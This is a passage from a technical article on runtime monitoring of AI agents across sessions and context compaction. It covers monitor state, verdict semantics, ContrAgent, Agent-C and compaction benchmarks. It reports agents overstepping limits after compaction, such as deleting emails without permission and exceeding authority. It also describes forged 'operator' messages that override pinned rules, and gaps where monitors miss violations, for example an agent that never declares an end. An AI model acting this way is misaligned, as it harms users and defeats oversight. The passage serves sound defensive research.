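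The result applies when a single rule has to meet both conditions. Dividing the conditions between two rules requires less of each. *Augmenting Semantic Web Service Description With Compositional Specification* (Solanki, Cau and Zedan, 2004) does this for web services that run one after the other. Each service comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a commitment that it keeps as long as the assumption holds. To show that two services in sequence keep the commitment, one needs an assumption that holds in every part of a run whenever it holds in the whole, so that each service can rely on it, and a commitment that holds in the whole whenever it holds in each part. Neither rule has to meet both conditions, so neither has to be a single-event rule.

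Solanki and colleagues work in interval temporal logic, where the two parts of a run share the state at the cut, so their conditions don't carry over exactly to event traces. By analogy, R1 and R3 could serve as commitments, and R2 and R4 only as assumptions. Their rule also requires that whatever is true when the first service ends must imply what the second requires at its start. Some information about the first run therefore has to reach the second.

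### Cuts that do no harm

Real sessions end only at certain points, but the induction needs to allow a cut between any two neighbouring events. *From Low-Level Events to Activities* (2019), a process-mining paper, cuts a log only where the time between two neighbouring events reaches a chosen threshold. In its example, events occur at times 1, 3, 4, 10 and 13, and the threshold is 5. Only the gap between 4 and 10 is long enough, so the log splits into a session of three events and a session of two.

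If cuts can fall only at such gaps, the induction splits a trace no further than the stretches between them. The trace is then in L exactly when every stretch is, and the order of events within a stretch can matter. For example, suppose sessions end only at gaps of an hour or more, and the rule is "every refund comes directly after an approval given less than an hour earlier". An approval and a refund that satisfy the rule always fall into the same session, so checking session by session is exact even though the rule compares two events. R1 to R4 contain no time limits, so an approval can wait longer than any threshold before the agent uses it, and no threshold would make session-by-session checking exact for these rules.

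It is more useful to ask what the first session leaves behind. Write L_u for the set of continuations that the rule still allows after a first session u. For R2 after Monday, L_u contains the traces with refunds of at most 200 euros. All four rules hold as long as nothing has happened. For rules with this property, session-by-session verdicts are right for every possible second session in exactly two situations:

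- L_u equals L, so the second session may do exactly what a fresh run may do.
- L_u is empty, so the rule has already failed for good.

If L_u equals L, then u passes, because L contains the empty trace and so L_u does too. The joined trace then passes exactly when the second session does. If L_u is empty, every trace that begins with u fails, including u itself.

In any other situation, some second session gets a wrong verdict. If u fails but a later event could still repair it, the failure becomes a false alarm once that event arrives. If u passes but L_u differs from L, some trace v is in only one of the two sets. The checker misses a violation if v is allowed only at a fresh start, and raises a false alarm if v is allowed only after u. Brzozowski and colleagues use the missed-violation case in one of their proofs, where two traces that are allowed separately but forbidden when joined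 show that the automaton has left its start state.

On Monday evening there is no unused approval, so R1 is back at its start and the cut doesn't affect it. The other three rules are no longer at their start, because 300 euros have been refunded, a case is open and consent has been withdrawn. Those three have wrong verdicts in the first table. If the manager approves the second refund that evening, R1 also gets a wrong verdict.

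A company could therefore get exact verdicts on R1 and R3 by ending sessions only when all cases are closed and all approvals have been used. This wouldn't help with R2 or R4, because the refunded total in R2 never returns to zero and, under R4 as written, nothing undoes a withdrawal.

### Starting where the last session stopped

The remedy is to save the monitor's state when a session ends and start the next session's monitor in that state. An automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the next event, so reading Monday's events, stopping, and continuing from the saved state on Tuesday leads to the same final state as reading all eight events without a break. This holds wherever the run is cut and for any number of sessions.

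| Rule | State after Monday | Requirement for Tuesday | Verdict after Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | no unused approval | unchanged | holds |
| R2 | 300 euros refunded | refunds of at most 200 euros | fails at the refund of 250 euros |
| R3 | closing owed | close the case, and any case opened later | holds |
| R4 | consent withdrawn | nobody reads the profile | fails at the reading |

If the manager approves the second refund on Monday evening, the saved state for R1 is "one unused approval". One refund on Tuesday then needs no new approval, so the false alarm disappears.

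Carrying the state forward corrects Tuesday's verdict but not Monday's. On Monday evening the monitor for R3 is still in "closing owed", which isn't an accepting state, so a checker that treats every session's end as final will still report a failure. The verdict on the whole run depends only on the state after the last session.

ContrAgent already has most of what this would take. It stores the remaining requirement during a run, and a program could save that and use it as Tuesday's rule. Xiao and colleagues' definition of a session also includes initial values for the counters and doesn't require them to be zero, so Tuesday's counter could start at 300 euros. But ContrAgent makes verdicts final when a session ends, and that would have to change.

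The method assumes that sessions run one after another. If two sessions start at the same time on Tuesday and both load the total of 300 euros, each can refund another 200 euros. The company has then paid 700 euros, and both monitors report that R2 holds.

If Monday's state is lost, a checker can avoid false alarms by starting in all the states from which the run could still comply. It follows them in parallel and reports a breach only if none of them leads to acceptance. A reported breach means that no possible Monday could have made Tuesday's trace acceptable. For R2, the checker catches refunds of more than 500 euros on Tuesday alone. For R1, it never reports anything, since there might have been enough unused approvals from Monday. It would miss both of the support agent's violations. Brzozowski and colleagues use this construction to find the smallest suffix-closed set containing L,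 and show that an automaton with n states can grow to as many as 2ⁿ − 1.

### What a monitor may forget

Saving the whole history would also work, but the monitor state is usually much smaller. Its minimum size depends on which histories are equivalent under the rule. Two histories u and u′ are equivalent if, for every continuation v, uv and u′v either both satisfy the rule or both violate it. A monitor doesn't need to distinguish between equivalent histories, because the same future events lead to the same verdict for both.

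A monitor must distinguish any two histories that aren't equivalent, because there is a continuation after which one passes and the other fails. If the monitor stored the same thing for both, it would give them the same verdict after that continuation, and one verdict would be wrong. This applies to any checker, however it stores information. John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in their 1957 theorem that a finite automaton can check the rule exactly when there are finitely many groups of equivalent histories. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group.

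R4 sorts histories into three groups: those without a withdrawal, those with a withdrawal and no later reading, and those that already contain a breach. The continuation "read" separates the first two because it is harmless without a withdrawal and a breach after one. Histories in the third group fail even if nothing more happens. For R4, all of Monday's trace is therefore equivalent to the single event "withdraw", so a monitor can discard the time at which the customer withdrew her consent and everything else that happened that day.

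To check R2, the monitor has to keep a running total of refunds. If one history has refunds of 300 euros and another has 301, a further refund of 200 euros brings the first to exactly the 500-euro limit and the second over it, so the monitor must distinguish the two histories. The same is true of any two different totals up to the limit, because a refund that brings the smaller total exactly to the limit takes the larger one over it. The 502 states counted earlier for whole euros fit into 9 bits, and the 50,002 for cents fit into 16. The monitor doesn't need to store how many refunds made up the total, when the agent paid them or why. Once the total has passed the limit, the monitor only needs to record that it has.

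Both states are tiny, but R2's can change more often over a long case. R4's state changes at most twice in a run, once at the withdrawal and once at a breach. R2's state changes at every refund until the limit is broken, so a saved copy that is one refund old can give a wrong verdict.

R1 has infinitely many groups, because it requires counting without an upper limit. In practice, though, counting even a thousand unused approvals takes only 10 bits. The stricter version of R1, which requires an approval since the last refund, needs three states, so a company that can accept the stricter rule has less to store.

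To report on several rules separately, a monitor must store every difference that matters to at least one of them. Tracking R2 in whole euros, R3 for a single case and R4 requires 502 × 2 × 3 = 3,012 combinations of states, which fit into 12 bits. If R3 applies to each case number separately, the monitor must also store which cases are open, so the memory it needs grows with the number of open cases.

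This holds only for the rules in force when the monitor discarded the rest of the history. Suppose the company adds a limit of two refunds per case on Wednesday. A saved total of 300 euros could come from one refund, which is within the new limit, or from three, which is over it. Raising the limit in R2 to 600 euros causes a similar problem. The support agent's total of 550 euros would then be acceptable, but the monitor saved only "exceeded", which could also mean a total of 5,000 euros. In both cases the company has to check the original events, if it still has them.

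## What can a monitor say when a session ends but the work may resume?

On Monday evening the support agent's session has ended and the case is still open, so R3 ("every opened case is later closed") fails in LTLf. Saving the monitor's state corrects Tuesday's verdict, but it doesn't help an operator who checks on Monday night. LTLf has only two verdicts, "holds" and "fails", and neither describes a duty that the agent can still fulfil.

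### Weak, neutral and strong readings

Hardware engineers have the same problem when a simulation stops but the chip would have kept running. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) defines three ways to judge a truncated run, meaning a finite run that might have continued. If part of a formula depends on events beyond the end, the weak reading counts that part as true and the strong reading counts it as false. The neutral reading is the ordinary one for finite traces, as in LTLf. Negation swaps weak and strong, so "not φ" holds weakly exactly when φ doesn't hold strongly.

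In R3, "F close" depends on what happens after Monday, so R3 holds weakly and fails strongly. R4 forbids reading the profile after the customer has withdrawn consent. It holds weakly because nobody has read it by Monday evening, but it fails strongly because somebody still could. To hold strongly, R4 would need proof that nobody will ever read the profile, and no finite trace can provide that. In general, on every finite trace, a formula that begins with G fails strongly and one that begins with F holds weakly.

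The weak reading suits a monitor that runs alongside a system and should raise an alarm only when something has already gone wrong, while the strong one suits a test that should continue until it has confirmed the correct output.

Eisner and colleagues also use the weak reading for hardware resets, which cut a run short and cancel its outstanding obligations. This makes sense for a chip that loses its pending requests when it restarts. But if a company treated the end of Monday's session as a reset, it would cancel the duty to close a case that is still open in its database. Eisner and colleagues' logic has an operator for truncating a run but none for reversing the truncation, which is what resuming a session does. Tuesday's monitor also can't determine from a stored "holds weakly" from Monday whether a case is open.

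A trace can also have a gap in the middle, for example because the logging service was down for an hour. *Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths* (Fisman and Kugler, 2018) explores ways to interpret such runs. For R4, a gap after the withdrawal could hide a forbidden read.

### Three and four verdicts

Another approach is to let the monitor return "unknown". *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes a logic with three verdicts. A rule is true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, false if every continuation violates it, and unknown otherwise. This meets two of the paper's requirements for a monitor. The monitor gives no final verdict while a continuation could still overturn it, and it gives a final verdict as soon as no continuation could. No logic with only two verdicts can meet the first requirement.

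The drawback is that R3 is unknown after every trace, whether or not a case is open. Bauer and colleagues therefore split "unknown" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the trace would satisfy the rule if it ended now. On the joined trace, the verdicts are:

| Reading | R3, Monday evening | R3, Tuesday evening | R4, Monday evening | R4, Tuesday evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
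| Weak | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Neutral (LTLf) | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| Strong | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Three verdicts | unknown | unknown | unknown | false |
| Four verdicts | presumably false | presumably true | presumably true | false |

Only the verdicts in the last row distinguish open cases from closed ones and temporary failures from permanent ones. They need no extra memory, because the automaton's state determines the verdict. An accepting state means "true" if every state the automaton can still reach is accepting, and "presumably true" otherwise. A non-accepting state means "false" if the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state, and "presumably false" otherwise.

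A "presumably" verdict does not estimate what the agent will do, although the word suggests a forecast. Suppose a support desk always opens a new case before it closes the previous one. If R3 covers all cases together, the monitor reports "presumably false" at every moment, even if the desk closes every case within a day. Reporting a verdict for each case avoids this.

The monitor can also make the opposite error. Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider point out that it can report "presumably true" after every step of an endless run that violates the rule. Suppose a rule requires a case to eventually stay with agent A for good or with agent B for good, but the two pass it back and forth forever. After each step the case is with one of them, which would satisfy the rule if the run ended there. Morgenstern and colleagues propose verdicts that depend on the type of rule, so that each verdict gives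 more information about the endless run.

The three-verdict logic can detect conflicts that the weak reading misses. Suppose another rule requires someone to read the profile after each case is opened. On Monday the customer withdrew consent before anyone had read it. The new rule now requires what R4 forbids, so every continuation breaks one of them. If a monitor checks the two rules as one formula, the three-verdict logic returns "false" on Monday. The weak reading accepts the formula because each rule, taken alone, could still be satisfied.

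### Why silence never refutes a promise

A monitor can permanently refute a rule only if it sees a finite trace that no continuation can repair. R3 has no such trace, because a continuation can always add the missing "close" events. No finite trace can confirm R3 either, since the agent can always open another case and leave it open. If the agent never stops for good, the monitor therefore can't decide R3, however long it watches.

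R4 is easier to refute, because a single forbidden reading refutes it permanently. An agent breaches a prohibition at a particular moment, but it breaks a promise without a deadline only by never doing what it promised.

Researchers call a rule monitorable if a monitor can reach a final verdict on it, but they define this in different ways. Bauer and colleagues call a rule monitorable after a given trace if at least one continuation leads to "true" or "false". *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a rule must be violation-monitorable, satisfaction-monitorable or both. A rule is violation-monitorable if some monitor reports every violation and never reports one wrongly, and satisfaction-monitorable if some monitor does the same for satisfaction.

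R3 fails both definitions, but a company can hide the problem by combining R3 and R4 into one formula. The combined rule meets the first definition, because a forbidden reading always leads to "false", but not the second, because the monitor still can't detect that a case will never be closed.

A time limit changes the result. "Close every case within seven days" is violation-monitorable because a violation is final once the seven days have passed. For metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the temporal operators, Amara and colleagues prove that a formula is violation-monitorable if every "until" without a time limit lies under an odd number of negations. F is shorthand for an "until", and G φ means "not F not φ", so the condition applies to both. In R4, both operators meet it. In R3, the outer G meets it, but "F close" does not, because it lies under an even number of negations.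 Giving "F close" a time limit would exempt it from the condition.

### Four ways to force an answer

For R3, somebody has to add information that the trace lacks. An explicit end event marks the run as complete. A deadline limits how long the agent may take. A timeout ends the trace after a period without events. A transfer passes the session's duty to a named successor, and the session's own part of the work counts as complete.

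| Method | Task abandoned | Task paused for a human | Task resumed after months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End event | may never arrive, so R3 stays undecided | false alarm if the pause counts as the end | new events follow a supposedly final one |
| Deadline | detects the failure if a clock triggers the check | counts the human's delay against the agent | reports a breach even if everyone agreed to the pause |
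| Timeout | detects the failure after the waiting period | false alarm if the human answers too late | new events start a trace without the old duties |
| Transfer | reports no failure if each session passes the duty on | needs a record of what the human does | the successor may no longer exist |

If the agent issues the end event when it decides its work is complete, it also decides when the monitor judges R3, and an agent that never declares an end never fails R3. The company could instead link the event to something outside the agent's control, such as a supervisor archiving the case. The case could then stay open overnight without a false alarm, but the verdict would depend on the supervisor remembering to archive it.

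A deadline can be set in hours or in agent actions, such as "close the case within the next twenty calls". Time spent waiting for a manager's approval counts toward a deadline in hours but not toward one in actions. However, an agent that abandons the task makes no more calls, so it never reaches a limit on actions. To enforce a deadline in hours, a monitor must be able to check the time even when no new event arrives. ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, can compare the time since an earlier event with a limit, but it does so only when a new event arrives, so it won't detect a missed deadline if nothing more happens on the case.

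Timeouts are attractive because they need no cooperation from the agent, but their length is a guess about how people behave. A 24-hour timeout would connect Monday's session to Tuesday's, but it would expire over a long weekend even if the work later resumed. A six-month timeout would allow for almost any pause, but the operator wouldn't learn of an abandoned case for six months. One compromise is to use a short timeout only to alert somebody and to leave the verdict at "presumably false".

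If sessions can transfer cases, the rule for each session becomes "every opened case is later closed or handed over". The next session's monitor must then start in the state "closing owed", or it won't check what happens to the inherited case. Even if every transfer works, each session can satisfy its rule by handing the case to the next, without anyone ever closing it. The company therefore needs a limit on the number of transfers or a deadline for the whole case. Neither ContrAgent nor Agent-C includes transfer among its rules for ending a session.

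### What ContrAgent does with an open obligation

Each rule in ContrAgent is a contract made up of an assumption about what the agent may expect from its surroundings and a guarantee about what the agent must do in return. For instance, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorizations, and the guarantee might be that refunds stay within the authorized limit. ContrAgent gives each part one of the four verdicts, considering only finite continuations, and then combines the two verdicts into one of three values.

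| Value | During the session | When the session ends |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | the assumption has failed for good | the trace violates the assumption |
| FAIL | the guarantee has failed for good and the assumption hasn't | the trace satisfies the assumption but violates the guarantee |
| ACTIVE | anything else | the trace satisfies both |

IDLE keeps the agent from being blamed for faults in its environment. R3 and R4 have no assumptions, so their contracts can only be ACTIVE or FAIL. R3's contract is ACTIVE both while the case is open and after the agent closes it, so the contract value doesn't show whether the agent has an outstanding obligation, although the four underlying verdicts do.

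ContrAgent keeps the open obligation, "F close", in its stored remaining requirement until a "close" event arrives. When the session ends, ContrAgent sends the agent a message for each pending guarantee, requesting the missing action. If the agent doesn't perform it, the contract changes from ACTIVE to FAIL.

This design works if the session is the whole job. But on Monday evening, the message would prompt the support agent to close a case that still needs a second refund. If the agent complied, R3 would hold, but the customer might have to open a new case.

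For R4, ContrAgent can intervene earlier, because it checks each proposed call before execution, rejects any that would make a contract fail permanently, and removes the rejected call from the trace. If Tuesday's monitor had a record of Monday's withdrawal and covered the subagent's calls, it would block the call that reads the profile. Blocking can't enforce R3, because no single call breaks it. Xiao and colleagues prove that, if the assumption holds, live monitoring and a later replay give the same verdict on all rules whose violations occur at a definite point. For R3, however, a replay can end in FAIL even though the live monitor reported ACTIVE after every event.

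A stricter rule can require the response to be the agent's next action. ContrAgent then prompts the agent for the required call and rejects every other call until the agent makes it. This settles the matter quickly, but it works better for a confirmation message than for a case that takes two days.

### ContrAgent's experiments

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks, none of which measures obligations left open at the end of a session. The only live test used SOPBench, in which an agent follows written procedures to serve customers of banks, hotels and five other kinds of organization. The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks per domain.

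| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt alone blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Completion of permitted tasks under ContrAgent fell to 68%, because a monitor can't make the model more capable.

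ContrAgent did less well on replays of recorded SOPBench runs, where it detected about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs across 23 models. Giving it perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to requirements that their contracts don't cover. For 19 of the 23 models, ContrAgent raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs.

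On AgentDojo, ContrAgent reduced the success rate of attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. This test was also a replay, so it doesn't show what an agent would have tried after a block. The contracts used the benchmark's list of legitimate targets for each task, and a company would have to compile its own. A second set of contracts reduced the rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues had derived it from the same attacks they tested it on. Of the attacks that the first set missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so no rule about tool calls could have stopped them.

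ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, and 97.0% of the records it flagged were unsafe. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, it checked 37 policy rules in 4,464 recorded runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but no task had four attempts free of violations. One rule explains most of this gap. The policies forbid writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, and 97% to 99% of Claude's successful runs broke this rule. Without it, the share of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts rises to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

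### Agent-C's search for a compliant continuation

Before each call, Agent-C's solver checks whether some continuation could still satisfy the whole policy. Such a continuation always exists for R3, so an open case never blocks a call.

The open case matters only when the model replies without a tool call, which ends the trace. On Monday evening, Agent-C would close the trace with its error event. The published algorithm then returns a result with no text, so the customer would not receive even a message saying that the agent would continue the next day. The guarantee that Kamath and colleagues prove for complete runs covers only those that end with the safe event.

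Because Agent-C checks the whole policy at once, it can detect the conflict between R4 and the rule that somebody must read the profile after each case is opened. ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so the contracts for both rules would remain ACTIVE on Monday until the session ended. It tests its contracts for conflicts beforehand, but these two would pass because a run can satisfy both if somebody reads the profile before the withdrawal.

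But early detection doesn't guarantee a sensible outcome. Suppose the agent uses a tool call to record that the customer has withdrawn consent. If nobody has read the profile yet, that call would leave no compliant way to continue, so Agent-C would discard it. The agent could then record the withdrawal only after reading the profile, which is what the customer was trying to prevent.

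## Do standing rules survive when an agent's context is compacted?

Agents can also lose track of earlier events within a single session, when their software compacts the context. The external trace continues unbroken, but the model's own record of the session now starts with a summary.

Suppose the agent's context is compacted on Monday, after the customer has withdrawn consent. A monitor outside the agent has read the "withdraw" event, so its automaton for R4 is in the state "withdrawn", and compaction doesn't change that. The agent's only record of the withdrawal is in the conversation. If the summary reads "300 euros refunded, case still open", it fits histories both with and without a withdrawal. R4 applies differently to these histories, so the agent no longer has the information it needs to comply. The summary also has to preserve R4 itself, whereas the monitor has the rule built into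 its automaton.

Some rules exist only in the conversation. If a customer writes "ask me before you refund anything" and nobody turns that rule into a formula, no monitor checks it.

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of compaction: deleting text such as old tool results by a fixed rule, summarising it, and compressing it with a method learned in training. Summarising is the default in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, Codex CLI restores its initial context after compaction, and only Gemini CLI checks its summary. Agents often compact before the window is full because models perform worse with long contexts. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that compaction has received almost no formal analysis, although it can lead to decisions that contradict the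 original conversation.

### Chen's experiment

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, introduces ConstraintRot, a benchmark that measures how often losing a rule leads an agent to violate it. In each of its nine tasks, the agent first receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, it receives a request that would normally involve breaking the rule. The agent responds with one tool call, and a program checks the call's arguments for a violation. The test environment doesn't execute the call.

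Chen ran each task three times on seven models under seven conditions, which makes 1,323 episodes. Three of the conditions show the main effect:

| Model | Violations, rule never stated | Violations, rule in context | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
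| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek broke the rules more often after compaction than when it had never received them. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule. But each model's figure comes from only 27 episodes, and the difference is just six episodes. There is stronger evidence that compaction increases violations overall. In a larger run on five of the models, it raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

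Chen then had a language model judge whether each compacted context still contained the rule. Across the five models analysed, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it hadn't. These episodes include two attack conditions, because an adversary who controls some of the text an agent reads can bias the summary against a rule. When three judges voted on 81 compaction episodes, the violation rates were 0% and 40%, although one judge labelled every rule as lost.

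In a further test on GLM-5.1, Chen changed only the summary. The model broke no rules in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. The violation rate was 60% with a summary that omitted the rule, and 0% when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is better evidence that the missing rule caused the violations than a comparison of episodes in which the rule did or didn't survive, because those episodes may also differ in other ways.

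Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows violation rates on the five company-specific tasks, with 15 episodes per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the failure comes from the model writing the summary, not the agent, but the table shows that both matter. Every agent had few violations when working from GLM's summaries, and GLM itself did badly with the other models' summaries. But with DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude did.

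### Which rules disappear

Five of the nine tasks use "soft" rules that a company could have set differently, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on non-English emails. The other four use "hard" safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of soft rules by 50 percentage points but violations of hard norms by only 6, so a safety test that covers only hard norms would miss most of the effect. R2 is a soft rule because no model could guess its 500-euro limit.

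The effect also depends on how the rule reaches the agent. Chen gave the same soft rules to three models through four channels:

| Channel | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message (the operator's fixed instructions) | 0 points |
| User instruction | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

The system message survives compaction here because the software doesn't compact it. A company can put R2 there in advance, but a customer who withdraws consent halfway through a conversation has no access to that message.

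Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. The 30% in the main experiment is therefore not an estimate for deployed agents, whose summaries may be much longer. But a long session can go through several compactions, and in Chen's test the violation rate reached 78% after four.

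The violation rate also depended on the compaction method. It was highest (38%) when the software kept only the most recent turns. Keeping both the oldest and the newest turns prevented all violations, but only because the scenarios state the rule at the beginning. That method wouldn't protect a rule the user adds later.

Chen repeated the test with the context managers of existing agent frameworks, running 20 episodes for each setup. With DeepSeek as the agent, the violation rate was 65% in LangGraph, 95% with LangMem's summariser, and 100% in AutoGen when it was set to keep only recent messages. The scenarios were still artificial, but the failure doesn't depend on Chen's own compaction code.

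Each of the nine rules is about a single event, so a guard without memory could have blocked every violation that Chen's program counted. The experiment shows the risk of relying on the agent to remember a rule, but it doesn't test rules about the order of events, such as R1 or R4.

### Evidence from other groups

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user told it to. The software compacted the context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then asked the agent to continue, without permitting any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

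The summary kept the instruction in 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37%, close to Chen's 38%). When the user's next message repeated the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. So an agent can break a rule that is still in its context, which never happened in Chen's judged episodes. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five wordings of the message, so they probably provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would.

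Wang and colleagues modelled this test on an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported that the agent OpenClaw began deleting her inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. The experiment shows that compaction can cause such a failure, but not that it caused this one.

Researchers inserted 15 different instructions into long recorded conversations, then compacted the conversations with several methods. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. No method preserved more than 28.6% of another 126 instructions, which users had written in software projects. Instructions survived more often if the user marked them as important, repeated them or gave them shortly before compaction, but they still didn't survive reliably.

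The conference paper *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) examined the written instructions of 20 agents in production. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compacted them using Claude Code's compaction prompt, 53% of the safety rules survived one round of compaction and 10% survived five. Software that reinserts its initial instructions after each round would avoid this loss for the rules in those instructions.

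*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from a laboratory at Tencent, tests what agents do when the summary omits the limits on their authority. Across four kinds of office and technical work, agents exceeded their authority in 87% of runs when the limits were missing and in none when the summary included them. The researchers left the limits out deliberately, so these figures don't indicate how often ordinary compaction loses a rule.

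By contrast, the current version of *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports a test of 90 runs with no unsafe actions, although the rule was missing or damaged in 20 of them. The tool descriptions in all 90 runs contained indirect hints about what was allowed, which may have been enough to prevent unsafe actions. Twenty runs is also a small sample. If the true violation rate in such runs were 10%, 20 runs would show no violations about one time in eight.

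Santos-Grueiro confirms that where a rule is stored affects whether it survives. He replayed recorded agent histories through the context managers of two frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands. Rules in the system message survived no matter how limited the space was. When space was tightest, the same rules stored as ordinary conversation survived in at most 16% of cases under every method that stayed within its space limit.

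### Do rules fade without compaction?

A competing explanation is that models follow a rule less reliably as the conversation grows, even if the rule remains in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), also a single-author preprint, finds that this happens with prohibitions but not with requirements. In each of 4,416 trials across 12 models, the model read eight formatting rules near the start of a technical investigation and later had to write a detailed report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it always included the required incident number.

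If the same held for tool calls, R4 would be more at risk than R3, but there is little evidence for the general pattern. Only four models have results for individual rules, and one of these, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost none. The decline is mostly in the ban on bullet points, which are a natural choice in a long report. Models followed the bans on headings, on the first person and on the word "however" in at least 87% of trials at every length. Qwen 3.5 also did badly on a requirement, adding a prescribed tag at the end of its answer in fewer than half of the trials. The content of a rule may therefore matter as much as whether it forbids or requires something.

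Separating the two explanations requires testing a long, uncompacted context. Chen tested GLM-5.1 on an uncompacted context, but it had only 5,900 tokens, whereas Gamage's contexts reached about 35,000. Wang and colleagues' email agent obeyed its instruction up to 100,000 tokens, but the message urging it to continue came only after compaction, so the results before and after compaction aren't fully comparable. Compaction clearly causes violations by itself, since Chen could produce or prevent them by editing the summary. Fading may add to them in some models.

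An operator can't fully protect a standing rule just by choosing when to compact. Waiting longer gives the rule more time to fade and makes it less likely to survive the summary. In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, around 90% of instructions survived when the context was 10,000 tokens long, and far fewer did at 100,000. Compacting earlier means compacting more often, and the rule can be lost each time.

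### Keeping the rule in the context

Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, stores the rules separately from the conversation. The software leaves them out of the summary, inserts them word for word after every compaction and checks that the new context contains them. With pinning, which used about 47 tokens per compaction, the violation rate was 0% for all seven models. The agents didn't become overcautious. On permitted versions of the tasks, they completed 99% of the actions, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full conversation.

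Pinning failed when a recent message claimed to come from the operator and declared the pinned rules obsolete, and the violation rate rose to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override from within the conversation reduced it to 10%. Real and forged updates reach the model as the same kind of text, so Chen argues that operators need a separate, trusted channel for changing rules. Pinning also requires a rule that somebody can quote, so it can't protect expectations that nobody has put into words.

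The software also has to recognise a rule before it can pin it. Wang and colleagues use a small language model that reads each user message and copies any standing instruction into a list. In their tests, the list contained over 90% of the instructions. The model would miss rules that arrive through memory or tool output, because it reads only user messages. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead classify every line of the agent's stored knowledge. Their program keeps safety rules intact, shortens the rest and raises an alarm if a rule is missing from the result. After five rounds, 96% of the rules remained.

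Pinned rules take up space, and if there are many, they may not all fit. An earlier version of Santos-Grueiro's paper tested SafeContext, which reserves part of the context for rules and can repeat them near the final request. The test used three small models with 260 tokens of context. SafeContext raised the share of answers that followed every rule to between 6% and 7%, from about 3% when old text was cut off. It brought no overall improvement over a well-structured summary.

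The current version replaces SafeContext with a design called ControlCapsule. Santos-Grueiro claims no measured advantage for it over a simpler method, which checks that the applicable rules fit and then repeats them word for word. In 25 of 48 constructed cases, the rules didn't fit. The software stopped in all 25 when it ran the check, but without it called the model with some rules missing.

ControlCapsule also includes an outside monitor that checks each proposed action, because a model may break a rule even when that rule is visible to it. The software records which rules applied and which were visible to the model at each decision. A trace of tool calls alone can show that the support agent read the profile after the withdrawal, but not whether the agent ignored the withdrawal or no longer had any record of it. The company would need to fix a different part of the system in each case.

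Pinning the text isn't enough for rules that depend on earlier events. If the software pins R2, the agent still knows after compaction that refunds are limited to 500 euros, but it may not know that it has already paid 300. The outside monitor keeps the current total anyway, so the software could insert that total next to the rule each time it compacts the context.

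## How does stored memory carry a violation from one session into the next?

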